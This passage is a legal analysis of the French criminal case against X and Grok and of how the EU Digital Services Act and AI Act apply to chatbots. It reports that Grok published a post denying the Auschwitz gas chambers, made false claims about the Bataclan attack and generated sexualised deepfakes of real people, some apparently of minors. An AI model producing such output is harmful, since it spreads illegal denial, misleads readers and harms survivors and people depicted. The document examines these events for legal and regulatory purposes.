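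EU law also forbids states to make hosting services monitor all the content they store. X would probably raise this against a filtering order, but the June 2026 ruling weakened the objection. The case concerned a French driving-assistance service that passed on users' warnings about roadside checks. As ACA-Europe explains, a service that uses an algorithm to decide whether, how and in what order its users' information appears has control over that information, and so loses both the hosting exemption and the protection against general monitoring. Grok's position is weaker than the driving service's, because Grok's software writes the replies as well as selecting what to show. Even a genuine host may have to block information if an order defines it so precisely that software can recognise it without anyone reading the messages.

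Retraining the model has the widest effects. A company can limit a change in the standing instructions to users in France. Retraining is harder to confine because it alters the numerical values the model uses to produce all its answers, and the company normally runs the same model in many countries. Unless the company paid to maintain a separate French version, a change that a French court required would also alter what Americans read. Retraining can also affect answers on related subjects, and it makes a false statement less likely but doesn't guarantee that it will never return.

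Readers outside France would probably lose nothing if Grok gave them accurate answers about Auschwitz. The objection to letting a French court require this worldwide is that another government could use the same power to impose its own version of a disputed past on everyone.

A court can prohibit a result and leave the company to choose the technical method, as the Hamburg court did in the Campact case. For a French order limited to France, the closest match would be to filter replies shown there and withhold the original post in the same territory. The company might still prefer to apply the filter everywhere because a single system is cheaper to run, but the effect abroad would then come from the company's decision rather than the French order.

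## How far has the French criminal case against X and Grok gone?

On 6 May 2026, the Paris prosecutor's office handed the case to investigating judges, who must decide whether to make Musk, Yaccarino and three companies formal suspects. No decision appears to have become public by early December. No court has ruled on Grok's Auschwitz post, which is a small part of a case mostly about child abuse images, sexual deepfakes and the handling of data.

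### Two earlier cases against Twitter

French associations had already brought two civil cases against the platform, then called Twitter, to get information.

In October 2012 French users posted antisemitic jokes and abuse under the hashtag #unbonjuif ("a good Jew"). Twitter took down some of the posts but would not say who had written them. UEJF, a union of Jewish students, and other associations asked a Paris judge to make Twitter identify the users. Twitter answered that it kept its data in the United States and would release it only on an American judge's order. On 24 January 2013 the Paris judge gave Twitter 15 days to hand over any data that could identify the users, with a penalty of €1,000 for each day it was late. The judge also told Twitter to give French users an easy way to report such posts. Twitter lost its appeal in June and passed data to the Paris prosecutor in July.

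The second case concerned moderation. In May 2020 UEJF, SOS Racisme and other associations sued Twitter's Irish company after a test in which, they said, it failed to remove most of the hateful posts they reported. In July 2021 a Paris court ordered the company to disclose documents on the staff and resources it used to fight such content in France, including how many people handled French reports and in what languages. The appeal court upheld the order on 20 January 2022, but no judge had yet considered whether Twitter moderated enough.

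Both orders relied on a rule of civil procedure that lets a party obtain evidence before a trial. An order like the one from 2013 would achieve little against Grok, because the Auschwitz post came from a known account rather than an anonymous author. The evidence at issue in 2022 is more relevant. To prove intent, a prosecutor needs internal documents on how the company instructs and checks its chatbot, and the associations litigated for 20 months to get an order for much simpler information.

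### How the investigation grew

The case began ten months before the Auschwitz post, with two reports alleging that X's algorithm, the software that selects which posts people see, was being used for foreign interference. One came from a member of parliament and the other from a senior official in a French public institution. The Parquet de Paris (2025), the city's prosecutor's office, announced in July 2025 that its cybercrime section had received both reports on 12 January.

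Hendrix (2026), in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*, identifies the member of parliament as Eric Bothorel, from President Macron's centrist party. Bothorel complained that the range of voices on X had narrowed, that the reasons for changes to the algorithm were unclear, and that Musk had personally intervened in running the platform. The official, a cybersecurity director, reported that a major change to the algorithm had brought a surge of hateful content intended to skew French political debate.

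The office spent six months on checks, with help from French researchers and public institutions. On 9 July it gave the investigation to the gendarmerie, a police force with military status. The inquiry covered the company and individuals. The two suspected offences were distorting the working of a data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one, in each case as an organised group. Both come from the part of the criminal code on hacking. The typical offender there breaks into somebody else's system, so it is debatable whether the offences fit a company that changes its own algorithm.

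Prosecutors added Grok's denial of the gas chambers to the case in November 2025. In early January 2026 they added the sexual deepfakes that Grok was producing from photographs of real people. Turki cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok generated about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which around 23,000 appeared to show minors.

On 3 February 2026, gendarmes searched X's Paris offices with Europol, the EU's police agency, present. That day, the Parquet de Paris (2026) said it had summoned Musk and Yaccarino to voluntary interviews on 20 April, as the people who managed X in fact or in law at the relevant time. It also called employees to appear as witnesses the same week. The prosecutors described their approach "at this stage" as constructive and said the interviews would let the two explain their position and any steps they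 planned to take to comply with French law.

Neither attended. Petrequin (2026), in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"*, reports that the office had said beforehand that their absence would not stop the investigation. In March it had also alerted the US Justice Department and the SEC, the American stock-market regulator, to its suspicion that someone might have orchestrated the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock-market listing planned for June. The office said the controversy came when X was "clearly losing momentum", which suggests a motive but doesn't show that anyone planned it.

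### One suspected offence among nine

The prosecutor's three statements show how the list of suspected offences grew. The first list was not exhaustive.

| Suspected offence | July 2025 | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorting the working of a data-processing system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fraudulently extracting data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Complicity in possessing and distributing child abuse images | – | Yes | Yes |
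| Sexual deepfakes of people who did not consent | – | Yes | Yes |
| Running an online platform for illegal transactions | – | Yes | Yes |
| Denial of a crime against humanity | – | Yes | Yes |
| Collecting personal data unlawfully | – | – | Yes |
| Processing personal data without adequate security | – | – | Yes |
| Breaching the secrecy of electronic correspondence | – | – | Yes |

Five of the nine headings in the May list concern data or private communications, and two concern sexual images. Denial carries at most one year in prison, while the most serious of the others, complicity in distributing child abuse images as an organised group, carries up to ten.

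The investigation of the Auschwitz post has nevertheless benefited from being part of a wider case. During a preliminary investigation, French police can search premises without the occupier's consent only if the suspected offence carries at least three years in prison and a judge agrees. Denial carries less, so a case about the post alone would not have allowed a forced search of X's offices. Investigators looking for evidence on deepfakes may have found documents that also explain how Grok came to deny the gas chambers. The prosecutor's office hasn't said what the search produced.

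The disadvantage of a combined case is that the denial charge may have to wait for the rest. Investigators can read the Auschwitz post quickly, but they need experts, internal records and probably foreign help to establish how X's algorithm worked. Judges can split a case and finish one part first, but the denial and deepfake charges both raise questions about who controlled Grok.

### What the prosecutor asked of the judges

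The police and prosecutors handle most French criminal cases. In complex ones, the prosecutor can ask for a judicial investigation (*information judiciaire*), led by investigating judges. The judges look for evidence both for and against the suspects, then decide whether there should be a trial.

The prosecutor's office made this request on 6 May and announced it the next day. It also asked the judges to place the three companies, Musk and Yaccarino under formal investigation (*mise en examen*). The judges may do so only if serious or concordant evidence makes it likely that the suspect took part in an offence. English-language reports often call this step "charges", but it is neither a conviction nor a decision to hold a trial. Once suspects are under formal investigation, their lawyers can read the file, ask for further inquiries and challenge the legality of the investigation.

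Judges normally place a person under formal investigation at an interview, after explaining the suspicions and hearing any response. Someone who stays abroad could block this by not turning up. The Paris prosecutor's office therefore asked the judges to summon all five suspects and, if they failed to appear, to issue a warrant that would itself place them under formal investigation.

Under French criminal procedure, a judge can issue an arrest warrant for a suspect who lives outside France. If the police search for him without success, he legally counts as being under formal investigation, which allows the judge to close the inquiry. A warrant for Musk would therefore allow the case to move towards a trial without his cooperation, but it would not bring him to Paris. It is less clear how a warrant would work for the three companies, since the police cannot arrest a company and the prosecutor's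 statement doesn't explain this.

The judges don't have to follow the request. If the evidence against someone is weaker, they can make that person an "assisted witness", an intermediate status that gives the person a right to a lawyer and rules out a trial unless the status changes. They can also decide each offence separately. Musk could become a formal suspect over the deepfakes but not over the Auschwitz post, for which the prosecution would have to overcome the difficulties about authorship, intent and the exemption for companies.

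If the judges place suspects under formal investigation, they can impose conditions such as bail. At the end of the inquiry, they either dismiss the case or send some or all of it to a criminal court. The process is likely to take years. Charles Onana's case will have lasted about seven years by the time of his appeal, although everyone knew who had written and published the words.

The request of 6 May also affects whether the denial charge can still be prosecuted, because only a sufficiently precise request could have restarted the one-year time limit before it ran out in November. The public statement names the offence but doesn't quote Grok, and the request itself is confidential. If the request quotes Grok's post, the charge survived. If neither the request nor any earlier written instruction to the gendarmes quotes it, the defence could argue that the charge has lapsed.

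### The months since May

Two reports from August 2026 discuss the case, but neither records a decision. *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026) reports that Johanna Brousse, the deputy prosecutor who heads the cybercrime section, called for Musk to be placed under formal investigation in a book due out on 2 September. That suggests the judges had not yet granted the request her office made in May.

Brousse also led the investigation of Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram. Police arrested Durov in August 2024 when his plane landed at Le Bourget, near Paris, and judges placed him under formal investigation with restrictions on his freedom. The allegations, which included letting criminals share child abuse images on Telegram, overlapped with those against X. The Durov case moved quickly at first because he had come to France. Musk would also risk arrest if the judges issued a warrant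 and he then travelled there.

Godard (2026), in *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X*, repeats press reports that several magistrates were considering whether to treat X as a co-author of its users' offences instead of a host. This could in theory lead to heavier penalties or even a block on the network in France. The claim deserves little weight because Godard names no magistrate and cites no court document. The prosecution may not need to reclassify X to deal with Grok's own replies, since the hosting exemption probably doesn't cover them.

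### The objection that the case is political

X and Musk have denied wrongdoing from the start. In July 2025 X called the investigation politically motivated and accused prosecutors of distorting French law "to serve a political agenda and, ultimately, restrict free speech". Hendrix reports that X said it had refused the authorities' demand for its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all users' posts. It also questioned the motives of the researchers who were to examine the algorithm. After the raid in February, X called the search "staged" and the allegations "baseless", and Musk called the raid a "political attack". When the case passed to the judges in May, Reuters could not immediately reach representatives of either (*Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026).

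Bothorel replied to the July statement by asking whether X thought itself above French, European and even American law. The prosecutor's office answered more soberly in May, saying that the case had begun with reports to the justice system and that its aim was to enforce the law and protect victims, both online and in real life. It added that this required platforms to comply with the law that applies on French territory.

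X's objection has some merit. A politician from the president's party made one of the two original complaints, the first allegations were about political influence, and a demand for every user's posts in real time is very broad. The office's language also blurs the difference between punishing a past offence and making a company change its behaviour, which is normally a regulator's task. The US Justice Department made a similar criticism when it refused to help the investigators. Brousse's book may give X's lawyers further material, but a French prosecutor is a party to the case, and the judges decide on formal investigation.

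But the objection is much weaker for the Auschwitz post. X made its fullest arguments in July 2025, four months before Grok published the denial, so they concern the algorithm and don't address this charge. Its later denials were general. The courts have long applied the offence to people with no connection to Musk, and the text of the post is public. X would do better to argue that nobody at the company intended the statement, because that defence doesn't depend on the prosecutor's motives.

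### What the associations' complaint adds

Prosecutors told AFP that they had added the post to the case when LDH and SOS Racisme had only said that they would complain, so the two groups did not bring it in. LDH's *Perquisition dans les locaux de X* (2026) confirms that the complaint went to the Paris prosecutor, and welcomes the February search as a step against hate speech. It also describes X as a far-right platform and urges politicians, institutions and the media to leave it. X can fairly describe LDH as an opponent, but French law allows associations to act over denial because they campaign on the subject.

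The complaint could matter more now that judges are in charge. Associations entitled to take legal action over denial can join a judicial investigation as civil parties at any point. Their lawyers could then read the file, ask the judges for particular inquiries, such as an expert report on Grok's instructions, and appeal if the judges dismissed the charge. The denial charge would then have a party dedicated to pursuing it, while the prosecutor has eight other charges to pursue.

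LDH and SOS Racisme also announced a report to Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content online. Pharos can pass a report to investigators and ask a platform to remove a post. Its power to order a removal without a judge covers mainly terrorist content and child abuse images, so it could not have ordered X to delete the Auschwitz post.

### What Arcom could do

The two associations also planned a joint referral to the media regulator, Arcom. The government raised suspected breaches of the Digital Services Act with Arcom too, according to The Independent. In their statement, the associations said Arcom was responsible for ensuring that platforms meet their duties on illegal content. Arcom has that role for platforms based in France, but it has much less power over X.

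Arcom is France's coordinator for the Digital Services Act. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish coordinator, supervises platforms established in Ireland, including X, and the European Commission oversees how the largest platforms handle systemic risks. Arcom therefore cannot fine X for failing to manage the risks that Grok creates. When the deepfake scandal broke, Coimisiún na Meán said in its statement on Grok that it was working with the Commission on the matter.

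Arcom can still collect evidence and pass it on. In January 2026 it warned X about Grok's sexualized images, according to MLex's *X warned by French media regulator on Grok’s sexualized images* (2026). The regulator said that users must have an easy way to report illegal content and that a human must review any challenge to the platform's decision. If X did not meet these requirements, people could complain to Arcom, which would gather evidence and could refer the matter to French prosecutors or the Irish regulator.

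The same route was open for the Auschwitz post. The useful evidence would be about X's procedures: who reported the post, when, what answer they received, and why it was still online two days later. Prosecutors already had the post, so referring it back to them would have added little without those details. The same details could help show a wider failure to deal with reports if they were sent to Dublin or Brussels.

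Arcom could not decide whether Grok's statement was false or criminal. According to Arcom's *Lutte contre la manipulation de l'information sur les plateformes en ligne* (2026), the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to manage systemic risks and does not ask regulators to judge the truth of individual posts. A criminal court can convict someone over a single sentence about the gas chambers, while a regulator has to show what that sentence reveals about how the company runs its service.

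## What does the Digital Services Act require of a platform with a built-in chatbot?

The Digital Services Act requires X to work out in advance what harm Grok could do on the platform and to take reasonable steps to reduce it. X can breach these duties through carelessness, so intent, which makes the French criminal case so difficult, matters much less here.

### Why the Act covers companies outside the EU

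The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to any company that offers an intermediary service to people in the Union, wherever the company is based (Article 2). An intermediary service carries or stores information that other people provide, as a social network does with its users' posts. The company must also have a "substantial connection" to the Union. This can be an office there, a large number of users relative to a member state's population, or activities that target a member state. Using the local language or currency, advertising locally or offering an app in the national app store can all be evidence of targeting. A company does not have a substantial connection just because people in the Union can open its website.

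The Act's test for coverage resembles the French targeting test, except that user numbers alone can bring a platform under the Act. X is covered because it has a company in Dublin. If X closed that company, its European users would still bring it under the Act, and it would have to appoint a legal representative in a member state.

### Illegal in France, lawful in Spain

The Digital Services Act relies on other laws to determine which statements are illegal and has no list of its own. Article 3 defines illegal content as any information that does not comply with EU law or the law of any member state, provided that the national law itself complies with EU law. The preamble states that it makes no difference which of the two makes the content illegal.

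The Auschwitz post is therefore illegal content because French law forbids it. Spanish law might not forbid it, because denial alone is not a crime in Spain. Read literally, the words "any Member State" make the post illegal content throughout the Union, but they don't oblige X to hide it from readers in Spain. An order to remove it would normally apply only in France. When X assesses its risks, it must take account of conditions specific to one member state, so it has to consider the danger that people in France will see Holocaust denial. It may deal with that danger in France alone. A company that wants one rule for all of Europe will in effect apply the strictest national law everywhere.

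The Act's definition of illegal content concerns the information, not the person responsible for it, and Grok's sentence would be a crime if someone in Lyon knowingly posted it. For that reason, neither of two objections X could raise seems convincing on this point. The first is that the French offence requires intent, and nobody may have intended Grok's words. The second is that the country-of-origin principle may prevent France from applying the offence to an Irish company.

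The condition about EU law matters more for other kinds of memory law. If a government banned criticism of its own wartime record, the ban would have to comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights for such criticism to count as illegal content under the Act.

### What X has to assess, and when

The strictest duties apply to very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (about a tenth of its population) and which the Commission has designated as such. It designated X, then still called Twitter, in April 2023. Under Article 34, such a platform must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that arise from its design, its functioning or the way people use it. The risks fall into four groups:

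- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as human dignity, non-discrimination and freedom of expression
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm to public health, to minors and to people's physical or mental well-being, and gender-based violence

The company must weigh how severe and how probable each risk is. The Act's preamble suggests considering how many people the harm could affect, whether it is irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. The company must examine its algorithms, moderation, terms of use and how it enforces them, as well as how people might manipulate the service. It must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the Commission on request. These documents would be valuable to a prosecutor as evidence of what managers knew about Grok, but the Act does not give prosecutors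 access to them.

The assessment is due at least once a year and before the platform introduces any function "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. X has used Grok on the platform since 2024, according to *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), a report by SCL, a British association for technology law. X was already a very large online platform by then. The function that lets users ask Grok questions under other people's posts most clearly called for a prior assessment, because it turns an answer to one person into a public statement.

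MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok*, a legal commentary, argues that the decisive issue is whether the company could have foreseen the harm, not whether it intended the harm or could have avoided every bad output. The commentary is about sexual deepfakes, but its reasoning also fits Holocaust denial. Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 gave the company warning, and the Commission can fine a company for negligence.

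### Where the two Grok answers fit

The Auschwitz post belongs in the first group, illegal content. It also relates to the second, because Holocaust denial attacks the dignity of survivors and accuses Jews of fraud. The preamble requires X to assess the spread of illegal content like this even if the platform's own terms allow it.

The Bataclan answer is harder to classify because it broke no French law on denial or false news. A lawful falsehood is relevant only if it contributes to one of the listed harms. The preamble directs companies to consider such material and mentions "misleading or deceptive content, including disinformation".

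The strongest reason to include the answer is its possible effect on civic discourse and public security. The false claim of an official cover-up could damage trust in public inquiries or feed hostility towards Muslims. Such hostility also bears on the right to non-discrimination. Survivors' distress might fit the fourth group, but the Act refers there to "serious negative consequences" for well-being, and one answer in English may not have caused them.

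The Commission would need evidence of a wider problem for both answers. A single post that reached a million people shows that harm is possible and could be large. To show that X failed to manage the risk, investigators would look for similar replies, earlier warnings, missing tests or slow responses to complaints.

### Measures, audits and fines

Article 35 requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures that fit the specific risks it has found. The article lists examples the company can choose from, including changes to the design of the service, faster handling of complaints, and testing and adapting algorithms. The item on AI-generated material covers only realistic images, audio and video, so it would not require a label on a written reply about Auschwitz.

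The Act's preamble cites a 2016 code of conduct under which platforms should process valid reports of illegal hate speech in less than 24 hours. Because this benchmark is in the preamble, it is not a binding deadline. Grok's post was still online two days after it appeared, but that doesn't prove X missed the benchmark, because it is not public when X received the first valid report.

At least once a year, the company must pay an independent auditor to check its compliance. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and the same firm may not audit the company for more than ten consecutive years. If the opinion is not "positive", the company has one month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify not following them. It must publish the assessment, its measures and the audit within three months of receiving the audit report, but may remove confidential passages.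 In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) call these documents legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. They describe a searchable library that their publication, Tech Policy Press, built to make the documents usable.

Only the Commission can enforce the duties on systemic risk, though a French criminal court can apply French criminal law to the same post. Before deciding against a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and let it reply. It can then fine the company up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, and impose further payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day the company fails to comply. It can separately fine a company up to 1 per cent of annual turnover for supplying misleading information.

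Unlike French press law, the Act puts the duty on the company itself and ties the fine to the size of the business.

Article 54 also lets users claim compensation for damage they suffered because of a breach of the Act. A Bataclan survivor with an X account could try to claim even though Grok named no victim. This would be difficult, because the survivor would have to prove that X breached a duty and that the breach caused the damage, perhaps by showing that a proper test would have detected the false story.

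### X's reports and the "related system" dispute

X's published assessments do not seem to have covered its chatbot, Grok. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, published on 3 December 2026, the law scholar Vergnolle (2026) reported that none of the three annual reports X had produced mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. The finding comes from a forthcoming study of how the Act should have prevented the scandal over sexual deepfakes.

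According to *Grok Unleashed* (2026), an earlier review by AI Forensics, a group that investigates algorithms, X's reports did name generative AI as a significant source of risk for illegal content, disinformation and fundamental rights, but they did not cite Grok. The two accounts are compatible. X seems to have treated AI material as something its users might bring to the platform, not as something its own corporate group's software would publish there.

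The measures in the reports reflect this. They included matching uploads against digital fingerprints of known abuse images and labelling manipulated media, neither of which would catch a newly written sentence about Zyklon B. X also listed "proactive detection" of content that breaks its rules, which could in principle catch one. Vergnolle adds that, according to internal documents reported in the press, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

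Whether X was entitled to leave Grok out of its risk assessment depends partly on the meaning of "related systems". Article 34 covers the platform's service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems", but the Act does not define the term. Vergnolle used corporate law to examine the connection between X and Grok. She found that Grok comes in three variants and is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it in either case.

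Yaşar (2026), in *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion. Yaşar notes that X users can open Grok in a tab, post its output directly, or tag its account, and that when xAI and X merged, Musk announced that they would combine their data, models and distribution. Yaşar also cites the preamble of the EU's separate AI Act, which places AI models embedded in very large platforms under the Digital Services Act's risk rules.

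The opposing arguments concern the law's purpose more than its wording. Legislators wrote the Digital Services Act with other people's content in mind, and Yaşar concedes that material a platform generates itself "does not sit comfortably within this framework". The AI Act also sets systemic risk duties for the most powerful models, but it defines the term differently. If both laws applied in full, a company might have to assess the same model twice.

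X would struggle to avoid assessing the risks from public replies such as the Auschwitz post, whether or not Grok counts as a separate product. If Grok is part of X or a related system, X must assess how it works. If Grok is a separate product, xAI would be a user of X, since the Act counts companies as users, and the post would be illegal content spreading through X's service, which X must also assess. Whether Grok is a related system matters more for the private Grok tab inside X, and for deciding whether X must change the model as well as how the platform displays its replies. On Yaşar's reading, X's duty to reduce risks would extend to safeguards in the model itself.

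The European Commission already treats Grok's functions on X as something X had to assess. When it opened an investigation in January 2026, it asked whether X had sent it a separate risk report before introducing them (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

### What the Commission considers inadequate

Two sets of preliminary findings from late 2026 indicate what the Commission expects. Neither is final, and both companies may contest them.

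The first, on 6 November, concerned TikTok's "For You" feed. The feed recommends more of the kinds of video a person watches, which can lead users into long sequences about sadness, isolation or body image. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* covers the company's risk assessment and its measures. In February the Commission had objected that TikTok did not adequately assess how features such as infinite scroll could harm users (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026)).

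Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that TikTok had identified some of the issues in its own assessments, but that investigators found it had not analysed them properly or set suitable safeguards. The Digital Services Act therefore requires a platform to do more than identify a risk.

Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined how TikTok reached the risk ratings in its 2025 report. TikTok gave a single set of ratings to a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks", rating severity "Medium-High" and probability "Likely". It lowered the overall risk from "Medium-High" to "Medium" after accounting for its safeguards. But TikTok disclosed little in the report about what the feed showed people after a first video, so outsiders could not tell how it had estimated the danger of a harmful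 sequence of videos.

TikTok also used the wrong kind of evidence to support the lower rating. Its main safeguard spaces out videos that are allowed individually but may do harm in a series. To show that the risk had fallen, TikTok cited removals of videos that broke its rules. As Isola explains, those figures can't show whether a user still sees a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also counted how many people used its optional tools but didn't measure what the tools achieved.

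On 3 December the European Commission addressed scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which had produced billions of impressions in the EU. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), it said that Meta had not properly assessed how severe and likely the risk was. It also said that Meta had not looked closely enough at tactics scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-generated videos in which public figures appear to recommend investments. The risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports, which the Commission took as a sign that the company had not learned from experience.

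In these cases, the Commission examined risks from both illegal and lawful content. Scam advertisements are illegal, like Grok's Auschwitz post, while most of the TikTok videos were lawful, like Grok's Bataclan answer. But scams cause measurable losses, and the TikTok case is based on harm to mental health. The Commission would find it harder to show that false history harms civic discourse.

If the Commission holds X to the same standard, X would have to examine how Grok comes to deny a crime, including in response to leading questions. A general paragraph about generative AI would not be enough. X would also have to update its assessment after an episode like that of July 2025.

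### A sample assessment for questions about history

The Act does not prescribe a form for an assessment. A useful assessment of a chatbot that answers history questions on a social network might rate separate risks as follows.

| Risk | Severity | Probability | Reach | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denying the Nazi genocide in a public reply in French | High: a crime in France, and copies outlast a correction | Low for neutral questions, higher for leading ones | Up to millions | Check each draft before it appears; review complaints within a day |
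| Adding invented atrocities to a real attack | Medium, but higher near an anniversary or election | Medium where false articles outnumber good sources | Large if the claim is already spreading | Check that each cited source supports the claim |
| Giving a wrong date or name | Low | High | Usually small | Show sources; make errors easy to report |
| Refusing a legitimate question about denial | Medium: restricts access to information | Depends on the filter | Everyone who asks | Test the filter with teachers and historians |

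Reach should be considered separately because some of the chatbot's answers are seen by far more people than others. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for families, tested Grok through its app, its website and its account on X, and notes that material on X can go viral. Most public replies probably have few readers, so the average audience is a poor measure of the danger. A company could have a person review any reply on a sensitive subject once it reaches a certain number of readers, which might have limited the spread of the Auschwitz post.

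The ratings need numerical evidence. Suppose a company asks its chatbot 3,000 neutral questions about the Holocaust in French and finds no denial. The true rate of denial could still be above zero. A standard statistical rule puts the upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, at about three divided by the number of tests, or 0.1 per cent here. If users ask 100,000 such questions a month, a rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about 100 denials.

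Suppose that 1,000 leading questions (for example, why engineers doubt the gas chambers) produce 20 denials. At that 2 per cent rate, 5,000 leading questions a month would produce about 100 more. The company adds a filter and repeats the test, and the filter stops 18 of the 20. The expected number of denials from leading questions falls to about ten a month. Because both tests measure the same thing, the company has the kind of evidence that TikTok's report lacked.

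If the filter also wrongly blocks 3 per cent of good answers to the neutral questions, 3,000 people a month get no answer about the Holocaust. Preventing about 90 denials in response to leading questions would not justify that, unless those denials were likely to reach very large audiences. The company could leave fewer people without an answer by having the chatbot rewrite a blocked draft from reliable sources instead of refusing. It would then test again, since the second draft might also be wrong.

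All these estimates assume that the test questions resemble what people really ask. The European Parliament and Council therefore encourage companies to test their assumptions with the groups most at risk and with independent experts. For this subject, that would mean survivors' associations, historians of the camps and people who study how deniers phrase their questions. The company should also test each language separately, because a chatbot that is reliable in English may not be in French.

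### Do these duties push companies to suppress lawful speech?

Critics fear that a company facing a fine of 6 per cent of turnover will remove anything that might cause trouble. Terms such as "civic discourse" are vague, and the company has to interpret them before any court does. A false claim about the Bataclan is lawful in France, yet X might suppress it, along with true but uncomfortable claims, to satisfy the Commission. The US government has made a broader version of this complaint. *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case*, an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land, reports that the EU's measures against large technology companies have drawn tariff threats and criticism over censorship from the United States.

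Under the Act, harm to freedom of expression is one of the systemic risks a platform must assess, so a company that suppresses lawful debate to reduce one risk creates another. According to the preamble, measures should also avoid unnecessary restrictions on the use of the service and give particular consideration to free expression. Instead of deleting content, companies can, for example, give authoritative sources more prominence or change what the algorithm recommends.

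The reply is weaker on incentives. In both the TikTok and the Meta findings, the Commission criticised a company for doing too little, which gives a cautious manager a reason to do more. The Act's safeguards may not help chatbot users either. The Act defines content moderation as action against material that users provide, and when a platform removes a user's post, it must give reasons and let the user complain. If a filter blocks a question to Grok, no post has been removed, so the user may have no right to an explanation.

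But the objection is weaker against controls on Grok's own replies than against the removal of users' posts. When X corrects a false answer from its group's own software, users can still post what they believe about the Bataclan. They may lose access to information, but that loss is negligible if a filter blocks the claim that the gas chambers were for disinfection. It would be more serious if a filter against denial of the genocide in Rwanda also blocked an accurate answer about Colonel Bagosora's acquittal on the conspiracy charge.

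## Which rules apply to a chatbot that is not part of a large platform?

Far fewer rules apply when a chatbot gives the same false answer through its own site or app. The French denial offence probably doesn't cover the answer, because one person reads it in private. The strictest duties of the Digital Services Act apply only to services that the European Commission has designated, and ChatGPT became the first designated chatbot on 31 August 2026. The EU's AI Act covers almost every chatbot offered in Europe, but it doesn't require true answers about the past.

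### Host, search engine or neither?

The Digital Services Act regulates hosting services and other intermediaries, which handle information from other people. An ordinary chatbot answer comes from the company's own software, so it doesn't fit that description. The Munich court held the same about Google's AI overview.

Other parts of a chatbot service are more like a platform. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) points to features such as ChatGPT's custom applications, and proposes treating the service as a hybrid of a platform and a search engine. Suppose a user publishes a custom chatbot instructed to deny the Holocaust. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, stores those instructions for the user, and could lose its exemption from liability if it ignored a valid complaint. The risk of liability helps against deliberate abuse of this kind, but not against errors in ordinary answers.

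The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". In February 2026, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* argued that this definition covers a service that composes an answer instead of listing links. The words "in any format" support that reading. The definition fits less well when a chatbot answers from what its model learned in training, without searching. A chatbot with no web search and no public sharing may be neither a host nor a search engine, in which case the Act would not apply to its answers.

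### What the ChatGPT designation covers

OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU. The figure for the six months to March 2026 was about 159.1 million, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*. That is about three and a half times the 45 million threshold for a very large online search engine. The Commission had hoped to decide on the designation by the end of March but took until the end of August.

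The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. It will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, as X must, and submit to independent audits. Those duties had not begun in early December 2026, and the designation is not a finding that OpenAI did anything wrong.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the decision covers. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that responds to users' prompts, "including by searching the web", according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the decision doesn't appear to separate search from chat, and leaves open whether it covers chat without a search. It suggests that chat could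 be included as a "related system" of the search engine, a term that also matters for Grok and X.

Without that argument, the law could treat the same answer differently depending on whether ChatGPT searched the web for it. If a user asks whether the Bataclan attackers mutilated their victims, ChatGPT may search the web and cite articles, in which case the answer clearly comes from the search function. If it answers a question about Auschwitz from its training alone, OpenAI could argue that no search engine was involved. The distinction seems artificial because the same software writes both answers and often determines automatically whether to search.

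OpenAI could also argue that a denial shown to one user is not public and therefore not illegal content. The Commission could still rely on the other listed risks, such as harm to fundamental rights or civic discourse. But the evidence would be harder to collect than on X, where anyone can find Grok's replies. Thousands of people might each receive a different version of a false answer without any outsider seeing it. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that vetted researchers will be able to request OpenAI's data to study systemic risks, which may partly solve this problem.

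The Commission would have to designate Grok's own site and app separately from X to impose the strictest duties on them as a search engine, and their search function would need to reach the same threshold. A smaller search engine has only basic duties, such as providing a contact point and clear terms of use.

### What the AI Act demands

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies to companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. It also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. So xAI can't avoid the Act by staying in the United States.

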